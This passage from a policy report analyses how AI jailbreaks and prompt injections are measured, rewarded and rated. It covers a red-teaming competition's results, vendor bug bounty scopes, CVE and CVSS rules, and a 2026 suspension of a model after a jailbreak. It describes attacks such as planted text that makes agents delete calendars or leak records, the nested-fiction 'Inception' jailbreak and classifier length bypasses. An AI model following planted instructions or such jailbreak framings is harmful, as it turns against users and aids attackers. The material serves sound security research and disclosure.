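The 2025 competition that included the medical clerk shows why the labels matter for measurement. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an overall success rate of 12.7% and breaks it down into four categories, none of which corresponds exactly to either kind of escalation. The last column applies the four questions to the five scenarios published in full.

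| Category | Direct | Planted text | All | Published examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breaches | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% | A clerk reveals another patient's records: unauthorized access |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% | Hidden text in a résumé wins the applicant a high score: neither |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% | An event listing makes an agent delete the user's calendar: unauthorized access. A user gets an agent to email advertisements for a fraudulent cryptocurrency: capability unlocking |
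| Conflicting objectives | 7.0% | None | 7.0% | An agent sells insulin at ten times the legal price: not clearly either |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% | |

The calendar and cryptocurrency attacks belong to the same category but need different defenses. The calendar agent's operator could require the user's confirmation before the agent deletes anything. Confirmation would not stop the cryptocurrency scheme, because the user wants to send the emails.

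The rates by category are not detailed enough to calculate a rate for each kind of escalation. The closest approximation compares confidentiality breaches, which are mostly unauthorized access, with prohibited content, which includes malicious code and scams. Attackers succeeded 17.1% of the time at the former and 8.9% at the latter, which suggests the agents were worse at protecting data than at withholding forbidden content. The gap is smaller for direct attacks (7.8% and 4.8%), so part of the overall difference comes from how the attackers delivered their instructions.

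Success rates differed most between delivery routes for prohibited actions, where direct attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, compared with 36.8% for attacks through planted text. The published examples suggest this is because the planted text was used for a routine task, deleting calendar entries, while the direct attack was used for a recognizable scam, promoting a fraudulent cryptocurrency. Because the two routes were used in different scenarios, the gap does not measure the effect of planting the text alone.

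The overall rate also depends on the mix of attacks the organizers chose. If 12.7% is a weighted average of the direct and planted rates, about a third of the sessions used planted text. With an even split, the same models and attacks would have produced an overall rate of 16.4%. The competition calculated its rates per user session, but its roughly 62,000 successes are only 3.4% of individual attempts.

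The automated judges accepted some attacks that broke no rule in any serious sense. One participant met the requirement for French output by getting an agent to repeat "week-end" a hundred times. Another told the insulin seller that its product was ten times more concentrated, so that the higher price seemed fair.

Gray Swan's newest public contest, which began in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, covers only planted text. Its results are therefore easier to interpret than those of a contest that mixes direct and planted attacks, but planted text can still serve different aims. If the organizers answered the four questions for every scenario in advance, they could publish separate success rates for unauthorized access and capability unlocking.

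## Which of the two do vendors and vulnerability programs treat as a security flaw?

A researcher who finds that an agent reveals other shoppers' addresses, as in request B, can usually report it as a security flaw and may get paid. Most security programs don't accept reports of prompts that make an agent plan a break-in, as in request A. Vendors do pay for some jailbreaks, occasionally a lot, but mostly through separate programs for selected researchers.

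### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. The vendors came from product lists by the market research firm Gartner and included model providers, makers of AI applications and suppliers of tools for training models. The researchers looked for each vendor's disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a flaw and which flaws the company will consider. They found 168 policies, some only a few lines long, and closely analyzed the 48 that mentioned AI flaws.

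About 36% of the vendors had no public channel for reports, not even an email address. Another 40% ran a bug bounty program, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a security contact. Overall, 18% of the vendors mentioned AI risks, compared with 48% of model providers.

The policies that did mention AI differed in which flaws they accepted. The table shows how often they put some of the main types in or out of scope. Model extraction means copying a model by studying its answers.

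| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The first two rows correspond to request B, and no policy excluded them. Jailbreaking, the usual route to request A, was in scope in only 3 of 11 cases. These counts are small and don't cover vendors that never mentioned jailbreaks, but the contrast with 17 out of 17 is hard to attribute to chance. Prompt injection falls in between, as expected, since attackers use it for both purposes.

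Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors explain how to report AI flaws, though eight of them offered only a separate, unpaid channel. The 115 "silent" vendors have policies that don't address AI. The remaining 103 are "restrictive", which is a harsh label for most of them, since only seven explicitly reject AI reports and the other 96 have no channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Silent vendors may still act on AI flaws. The coding tool Cursor has a policy that never mentions them, yet the company has fixed one that let a prompt injection run arbitrary code.

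Only 33 of the bounty programs published rewards that applied to AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most severe conventional flaw.

The study covers policies up to August 2025, and several of the largest vendors have since changed their rules.

### OpenAI's three programs

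OpenAI was one of the eight vendors with only an unpaid channel for AI flaws. It now divides reports among three paid programs.

OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty accepts reports of access to data or features beyond a user's permissions, which would include request B if it happened in an OpenAI product. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and Codex can now earn up to $30,000. Exceptional ones can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses for things like a high-quality report.

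OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for harms that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The program accepts attacks in which planted text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to the journalist Quinn. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are mild, such as getting a model to use rude language or give information that is easy to find with a search engine.

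More serious jailbreaks go to private campaigns. In July, OpenAI (2026) made one of these a continuing program and doubled its top reward to $50,000. To earn it, a researcher must find a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of biosafety tests on the company's newest models. Participants must apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

These programs don't exactly match the two kinds of escalation. An attacker who uses a planted email to make a stranger's agent hand over private files has gained unauthorized access, as in request B, but OpenAI lists this attack under safety, where the maximum reward is less than a tenth of what an exceptional security flaw can earn. OpenAI seems to separate the two by whether the fault is in ordinary code or in the model's behavior. It can transfer reports between its two public programs, so a hijacking that exposes a fault in the code might end up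 in the one that pays more.

Nor do the rewards suggest that OpenAI considers all jailbreaks trivial. A universal biology jailbreak can earn more than most critical security flaws.

### Google and Microsoft judge the result

In October 2025, Google started a reward program for flaws in its AI products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, which Google regards as content problems. The program pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in flagship products such as Search and Gemini, and up to $15,000 for attacks that extract sensitive data. Bonuses can raise the top reward to $30,000 (McDade, 2025, *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*).

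Google seems to pay for the result of an attack and ignore the method, which would explain why it excludes prompt injection even though that is one of the main ways to carry out the attacks it rewards. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a calendar invitation that makes the recipient's AI act in ways they never intended. That attack qualifies for a reward, but the same words would not if the attacker typed them into their own chat.

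Microsoft applies similar reasoning in its severity ratings. Prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. The rating drops one level, to important, if the user has to click something. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, required no click.

Microsoft does not give harmful content a severity rating and decides only whether to investigate a report. It may investigate "malicious uses", a category that covers output that greatly reduces the effort or expertise needed to do harm, particularly when the information or tools are hard to find elsewhere. This is close to a definition of capability gain. A report of request A in a Microsoft product could therefore be in scope, but Microsoft's staff could not use the ratings to rank it against a data theft.

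### Programs that pay for jailbreaks

Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks for longer than most vendors. In 2024, it invited researchers to find universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas, including cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $15,000. In May 2025, it launched a program that offered up to $25,000 but covered only the weapons topics (Anthropic, 2025). According to the forum essay, the maximum is now $35,000, for jailbreaks that get a model to answer a predetermined set of harmful biology questions. Like OpenAI's biology program, Anthropic's current program requires an accepted application or an invitation, and a nondisclosure agreement.

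In the summer of 2026, when Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5, it opened a program on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, for researchers who find ways past the model's cyber safeguards. The announcement included a draft severity scale but no bounty amounts. Anthropic has a particular reason to want these reports, because a broad jailbreak would undermine the case for selling Fable 5 to the public at all.

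Mozilla's 0DIN program rewards reports of flaws in many companies' models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 0DIN's *Program Scope* sets a price for each kind of flaw:

- $15,000 for extracting a model's weights
- $5,000 for inserting harmful or misleading material into data that a model reads or produces
- $2,500 for escaping a sandbox through the model's ability to run code or use tools
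- $500 to $1,000 for bypassing safety guardrails to get restricted content
- $100 for extracting a system prompt

0DIN therefore pays at least two and a half times as much for a sandbox escape as for an ordinary jailbreak. It also rejects some jailbreaks, such as those for Claude models that only produce information about illicit drugs. Its list offers $100 for system prompts but marks that category as not applicable for every model it names. Microsoft does not treat extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability either, and Anthropic publishes its own system prompts.

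The next table compares the programs. Microsoft's entry describes its severity ratings, which do not set rewards.

| Program | Reaching other people's data or systems | Getting forbidden help | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | In scope | Out of scope | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacking a victim's agent, if it works at least half the time | Jailbreaks out of scope | $7,500 |
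| OpenAI Bio Bounty (private) | Not covered | Universal biology jailbreaks | $50,000 |
| Google AI reward program | In scope | Out of scope | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft severity ratings | Critical or important | Sometimes in scope, never rated | None set |
| Anthropic biology program (private) | Not covered | Universal biology jailbreaks | $35,000 |
| Anthropic program for Fable 5 | Not covered | Cyber jailbreaks | Not announced |
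| Mozilla 0DIN | Sandbox escapes, $2,500 | Guardrail jailbreaks, $500 to $1,000 | $15,000, for model weights |

The largest jailbreak rewards have conditions that make them hard to win, such as requiring a universal jailbreak. A researcher who gets one useful answer about one pathogen has not met that requirement, and may earn a small discretionary award from OpenAI or nothing.

### Does a usage policy count as a security policy?

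Outside the vendors' own programs, the CVE program comes closest to providing a common definition of a security flaw. It gives publicly disclosed vulnerabilities standard identifiers, such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak, so that everyone can tell which flaw is meant. Organizations called numbering authorities assign the identifiers, and many of these organizations are vendors that assign them for their own products.

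The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability in two parts. The first is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is any situation or behavior that lets someone violate an "explicit or implicit" security policy. Only a semicolon separates the parts, so it is unclear whether a flaw must satisfy both.

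Request B satisfies both parts, because it exposes private data and violates the retailer's rules on who may see that data. Request A does not harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the retailer's or the vendor's systems, so whether it counts as a security flaw depends on the second part, specifically on whether a vendor's usage policy is a security policy.

There is a reasonable case that unlocking forbidden capabilities is a security flaw. The usage policy explicitly forbids cyberattacks, and vendors build classifiers to enforce it. The CVE rules list an attacker gaining access as one example of a security impact, but they also allow for "another violation of security policy", so the lack of new access doesn't rule this out. They forbid numbering authorities from deciding solely because a product uses AI. If an authority can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort,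 it should assign an identifier.

The case against seems stronger, because a usage policy mostly tells customers how to behave, while a security policy normally specifies what a system must allow or prevent. Someone who commits fraud by email breaks the email provider's terms, but the email software has no flaw. Under the CVE rules, getting past "inherently imperfect" detection also should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. A classifier that sometimes misses an attack is imperfect in this way, and so, arguably, is a model that sometimes fails to refuse.

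Some jailbreaks could still qualify under those exceptions. For example, if a classifier reads only the first 10,000 words of a conversation, an attacker could put the forbidden request after that point. The vendor can identify this fault, fix it and test the fix. Persuading a model with a false cover story does not exploit a fault of this kind.

A vendor that is a numbering authority usually decides first whether a flaw in its own products gets a CVE identifier. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and policy bypasses from its policy on assigning identifiers. It also generally assigns none for flaws on its own servers, so a request B in ChatGPT might not get one either. EchoLeak, however, has an identifier even though Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. Because a vendor may leave out server flaws for this reason alone, a missing identifier is weak evidence that it sees no security flaw.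 If a vendor refuses to assign an identifier and the flaw is public, a body higher up in the CVE program can decide that it is a vulnerability and have another authority assign one.

The CVE program has been working on clearer guidance for AI. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) for October 1 describe a draft playbook from its AI working group, which covers prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The group told the board that most problems arise in the applications built on models rather than in the models themselves. That description fits request B, where the fault is in how the retailer connected the agent to its database, but fits request A only marginally. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a related catalog of the underlying weaknesses in software, also treats the two separately. Its entry for prompt injection warns that jailbreaking may have a different root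 cause and need a different entry.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors handle software flaws, has announced a jailbreak much as it would a vulnerability. In April 2025 it published a notice about a jailbreak called "Inception", in which the user asks a model to imagine a fictional scenario, then moves to a second scenario where the model acts as if it had no safety rules. Much the same wording worked on several companies' models. CERT/CC considered the jailbreak low severity on its own but said it could be used to get help with subjects such as weapons and malware.

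The notice shows that security institutions can publicize a jailbreak without first settling whether it gives anyone access. It is a limited precedent because a CERT/CC notice is not a CVE identifier, and it is unclear how many identifiers a jailbreak would need. Under the CVE rules, products that have the same flaw but share no vulnerable code should get separate identifiers, so one prompt could need an identifier for each company's model. The rules also call for separate identifiers when a vendor can fix two flaws independently, but nobody may know whether two variants of a jailbreak can be fixed independently until the vendor has retrained the model.

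### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks

Piao and colleagues recorded the reasons vendors gave in their policies for excluding AI flaws of all kinds, including hallucinations. Eight vendors wanted a demonstrable impact, seven considered the behavior normal for a model, five cited poor reproducibility, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch the problem directly.

The last reason is the most important for jailbreaks. A conventional bounty pays for a fault that an engineer can find in the code and remove. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contrast such faults with abuse risks, which are often inherent in a product's features and call for protections against large-scale exploitation instead of a single fix. OpenAI has likewise argued that model safety problems are not isolated flaws it can fix directly. This is true of a model's general susceptibility to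 persuasion, but less true of individual techniques, such as the bypass of Fable 5 that Anthropic blocked with a new classifier.

Jailbreaks are awkward to price because one prompt can have many variants. If a vendor paid for each prompt that worked, a researcher could reword one fifty times and send in fifty reports. The private programs avoid this by paying for a universal jailbreak that passes a fixed test. For example, when OpenAI's biology program covered GPT-5.5, the jailbreak had to get past all five of the company's questions. The test gives both sides a clear standard, but it doesn't cover anything outside the chosen questions.

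Google has also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This is a good reason to leave most jailbreaks out of a security program, since the person who receives the offensive joke is the person who worked to get it. But the argument shows only that no other user of the product is harmed. It fails for request A because the harm falls outside the session, on the company that the customer breaks into.

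Some forbidden help is also easy to get elsewhere. Google's (2023) criteria for its earlier AI rewards excluded harmful uses that other tools made possible, such as finding a vulnerability in open-source software, which analysis tools could already do. This reason for exclusion gets weaker as models improve, because a search engine or public scanner is less likely to offer the same help as a strong model.

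Piao and colleagues compare agents to spell-checkers in the vendors' defense, since nobody expects a spell-checker's maker to stop it from correcting the grammar in an abusive letter. But a spell-checker adds very little to the abuse, while an agent that writes and tests attack code may supply most of the skill the attack requires.

### Serious misuse may go unreported

The forum essay argues that current programs are too narrow. It calls for every leading AI company to pay for jailbreaks that substantially help with cyberattacks or with weapons capable of mass casualties, and to accept reports from the public as far as possible.

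Request A shows the gap. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets an OpenAI model to write working ransomware. The Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, and the biology program doesn't cover ransomware. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to "user harm" and have a discrete remedy. But the likely victim of ransomware may never have used the model, and OpenAI has said such problems lack a discrete remedy.

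The researcher can still report the prompt without a reward. OpenAI encourages people to send safety problems through dedicated channels, and Google has reporting tools in its products. Someone who finds a jailbreak by accident may be willing to report it without pay, but a skilled person is less likely to spend weeks looking for one, especially if they might find a security flaw that earns $30,000 in the same time.

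Nobody has measured how many dangerous jailbreaks go unreported as a result. When checked for the essay, OpenAI's safety program had rewarded only six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The essay says this is most likely because OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but that too few people may have known about the program or OpenAI may have been reluctant to pay. OpenAI does not publish which reports it rejected, so outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

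Piao and colleagues found a wider mismatch between policies and reported harm. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents in their data, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The figures warrant caution because journalists are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a quietly fixed data leak, and many of these incidents involved no jailbreak. The researchers recommend that vendors at least track such problems, even if they don't pay for reports.

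### The 50% rule

The essay's other main complaint is that OpenAI's reproducibility standard, which asks that a hijacking work at least half the time, is far too strict because a rare success can still do great damage.

Simple arithmetic supports the complaint. If a planted email hijacks an agent only 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends it to 100 people has a 99.4% chance of hijacking at least one agent (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.994). Sending another email costs almost nothing, so a success rate far below OpenAI's threshold can be enough for an attacker.

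Vendors have a practical reason to prefer reliable attacks, because they are easier to verify and fix. An attack that works half the time has less than a 1% chance of failing seven times in a row by luck, so seven straight failures after a repair suggest that the repair worked. An attack that works 2% of the time would have to fail about 240 times in a row to give the same confidence. Running that many tests used to be a serious burden for a person working by hand, but it is a modest one for a company that can run its own agent automatically hundreds of times.

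OpenAI's rule may also be more flexible than the 50% figure suggests. The essay quotes another part of the program's wording, which accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the result has a high impact and the researcher can show that it was more than a fluke. If OpenAI applies that wording generously, an attack that works 5% of the time and empties a victim's inbox could still qualify. But a researcher deciding whether to spend a month on such an attack cannot know how flexibly OpenAI will treat its published 50% threshold.

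The author goes further and suggests that one successful case might be enough. That is sensible for the theft of someone's data, because a single leak is already a harm and the vendor's logs can confirm it. It works less well for help that the model is supposed to refuse, because one alarming answer may be wrong or incomplete, and an attacker who needs dozens of correct steps will not get far with a jailbreak that works once in a thousand attempts.

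## How should the severity of each be measured?

Vendors use severity to decide which flaws to fix first, and many bounty programs use it to set payments. The usual measure for ordinary software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It can score request B, where a customer gets another shopper's address from the retailer's agent, but it has almost nothing to measure in request A, where a customer jailbreaks the agent into planning a break-in at another company. Anthropic proposed a separate scale for such jailbreaks in the summer of 2026, after a dispute over one jailbreak had taken Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks.

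### Scoring an access flaw with CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security response teams, defines four groups of metrics in its specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*. Base metrics describe the flaw itself and stay constant over time and across users. Threat metrics change over time, environmental metrics depend on where an organization uses the product, and supplemental metrics add further information. People usually quote the base score, which combines how easily someone can exploit the flaw with the harm to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can alter it) and availability (whether the system keeps working).

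Version 4.0 uses a lookup table, so the formula in the older version 3.1 is easier to follow by hand. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* works through that formula for a flaw that only exposes data, as in request B. Suppose the retailer's agent can read every order and any logged-in customer can get it to look up a stranger's address.

| Metric | Setting for request B | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network: the attacker uses a web chat | 0.85 |
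| Attack complexity | Low: asking is enough | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | Low: an ordinary customer login | 0.62 |
| User interaction | None: the victim does nothing | 0.85 |
| Scope | Unchanged: the harm stays within the retailer's system | No value |
| Confidentiality | High: the agent can reveal any customer's record | 0.56 |
| Integrity | None: the attacker changes nothing | 0 |
| Availability | None: the shop keeps running | 0 |

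The calculation has three steps:

1. Impact: 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)(1 − 0)] ≈ 3.60.
2. Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84.
3. Base score: the sum is about 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5.

CloudSEK's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* lists scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or more as Critical. Small changes to request B can move it into another severity band.

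| Change to request B | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | Medium |
| The attacker doesn't have to log in | 7.5 | High |
| The attacker can also alter other customers' records | 8.1 | High |
| The agent can reveal only a small amount of data | 4.3 | Medium |
| The attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | 5.3 | Medium |

The last row shows a weakness in using CVSS for agents. Attack complexity can only be Low or High, and neither setting measures how often an attack works. If the model refuses nearly every improper request, a scorer might reasonably choose High, which lowers the score from 6.5 to 5.3. But an attacker who automates the attempts will probably get an address eventually, so the lower score overstates how well the refusals protect customers.

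CVSS scores also don't reflect the number of victims. The impact on confidentiality can only be rated None, Low or High, so a flaw that exposes 10,000 customer records and one that exposes a million can both score 6.5.

### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

Vendors need some way to rank jailbreaks, because there will always be more of them and a vendor can't treat every one as an emergency. In June 2026, the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains.

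Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, published in July 2026, has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences if misused |
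| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or very easy to find |

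Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, whereas ease of weaponization concerns skill at prompting language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker needs the expertise the model was supposed to provide just to pick out those three.

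A scorer adds up the scores on the four axes to get the level. If capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

The scorer may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, the vendor has no near-term fix, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unresolved finding.

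Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, described two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. Getting a model to produce an SQL injection that appears in common tutorials is CJS-0.

### Log4Shell on both scales

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep logs. An attacker could run their own code on a server by getting it to log specially written text. Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* gives the flaw's base score as 10.0, the maximum, because the attack is easy, works over a network, needs no login and no action by the victim, and does serious harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

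Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds the Log4Shell vulnerability. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been very valuable to an attacker. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same output gives an attacker nothing new.

| | December 2021, before disclosure | Today |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score of the flaw | 10.0 | 10.0 |
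| Capability gain from the jailbreak | High | Zero |
| CJS level of the jailbreak | Up to CJS-4 | CJS-0 |

The 2021 level depends partly on judgment. If the technique could find only Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, and it would also score zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher kept it secret. The sum might then be modest, but Anthropic gives a new critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an output that can justify a higher level.

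The two scales give different ratings today because they measure different things. The base score measures what an attacker can do to a server that still has the flaw, and a server that nobody has patched since 2021 is as vulnerable as ever. The CJS level measures what the jailbreak adds to the attacker's other options. A company needs the base score to decide whether to patch, and a vendor needs the CJS level to decide how quickly to change its classifiers.

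### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy also discussed the problem with US officials, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

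On June 12, Anthropic received a directive barring foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable and Mythos models. Because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone. Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. The US had never before restricted an AI model in this way, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

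The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. The administration's public case rested on the source of the report and on Anthropic's response to it. Officials described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner", and CNAS writes that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the company had refused to fix it, according to a news report listed in Qiaeru's *Fable 5 is back* (2026). If officials believed that anyone could now use Fable 5 to attack US systems and that Anthropic wouldn't act, they had a reason to issue the order before settling every technical question.

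Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed that the danger was new. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that a demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all frontier model releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

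Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). She is an outside expert, but Anthropic gave her the report. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor, because the Pentagon had recently named the company a supply-chain risk and senior officials had publicly clashed with its leaders. This makes it harder to tell how much the jailbreak alone influenced the government's decision.

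Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

This is strong evidence that the reported output gave attackers little they couldn't already get, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might have found flaws in other code that are harder to detect. To rule that out, testers would have to try the technique on code with flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the material in the report.

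The government relaxed the restrictions in stages. On June 26, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected US organizations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's return and fallout*. Anthropic meanwhile trained its new classifier to block the reported technique. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

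Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The favorable judgment of the old safeguards is notable because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. But the public has only Anthropic's account of that judgment.

### Other jailbreaks of Fable 5

Other techniques besides Amazon's were also in dispute. CNAS, citing Anthropic's own documentation, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, then extended it to multi-step agent work within days. Resilient Cyber reports that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, also claimed success using lookalike text characters and fictional stories.

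A government institute reportedly "jailbroke" the model within hours, while Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both can be true, because a jailbreak can work throughout a long agent task and still unlock only a narrow range of help. People who hear about the institute's result may reasonably imagine that the jailbreak unlocked more than that.

An independent test in July supports Anthropic's general claim. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit FAR.AI, measures how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI reported that it broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, while those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. The test came after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so it doesn't show how the June 9 version would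 have done.

### Would a score have prevented the suspension?

Amazon's finding looks like CJS-0, or a low level if its speed or convenience counts as some gain. That rating depends on the comparison with weaker models. Anthropic had already told officials that other models could do the same, but the government had little reason to take the company's word for it. A shared scale would have made it clear which fact needed checking, though someone both sides trusted would still have had to check it.

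CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants, and test it against other companies' models before the government chooses a response. Trying variants would help with the gap in Anthropic's comparison, since a variant might reach flaws that the original report didn't cover.

CNAS also proposes four axes of its own:

- Universality: whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in one field, or several fields.
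- Depth: whether it lasts for one exchange, a longer conversation, or a long agent task.
- Unlocks: how dangerous the resulting help is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere.
- Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

Three of these resemble Anthropic's axes, but depth has no direct equivalent. Depth matters for agents because a break-in can take hundreds of steps. A jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer may be useless to an attacker if the agent refuses to continue at step ten.

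### A vendor grading its own model

Anthropic drafted the CJS scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and the scale would grade Anthropic's own products, among others. Resilient Cyber compares this to how some software companies maintain their own vulnerability scores, and expects it to raise the same doubts about credibility.

The timing supports those doubts somewhat. Anthropic's main defense in June was that other models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. A few weeks later, it published a scale that scores a finding zero if other models can do the same thing. The rule is sensible, since a jailbreak that adds nothing does little harm, but it also suits Anthropic.

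The floor rule stops a vendor from lowering a calculated level, but the vendor can still choose low scores for the individual axes. Capability gain is the easiest score to influence because it depends on which rival models and tasks the vendor tests. Gleave criticizes this kind of control in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which argues that AI companies dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release.

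In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed its own CVSS-style rating, which covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A forum of competitors is less likely than a single vendor to favor one company's model, but its members share an interest in low scores.

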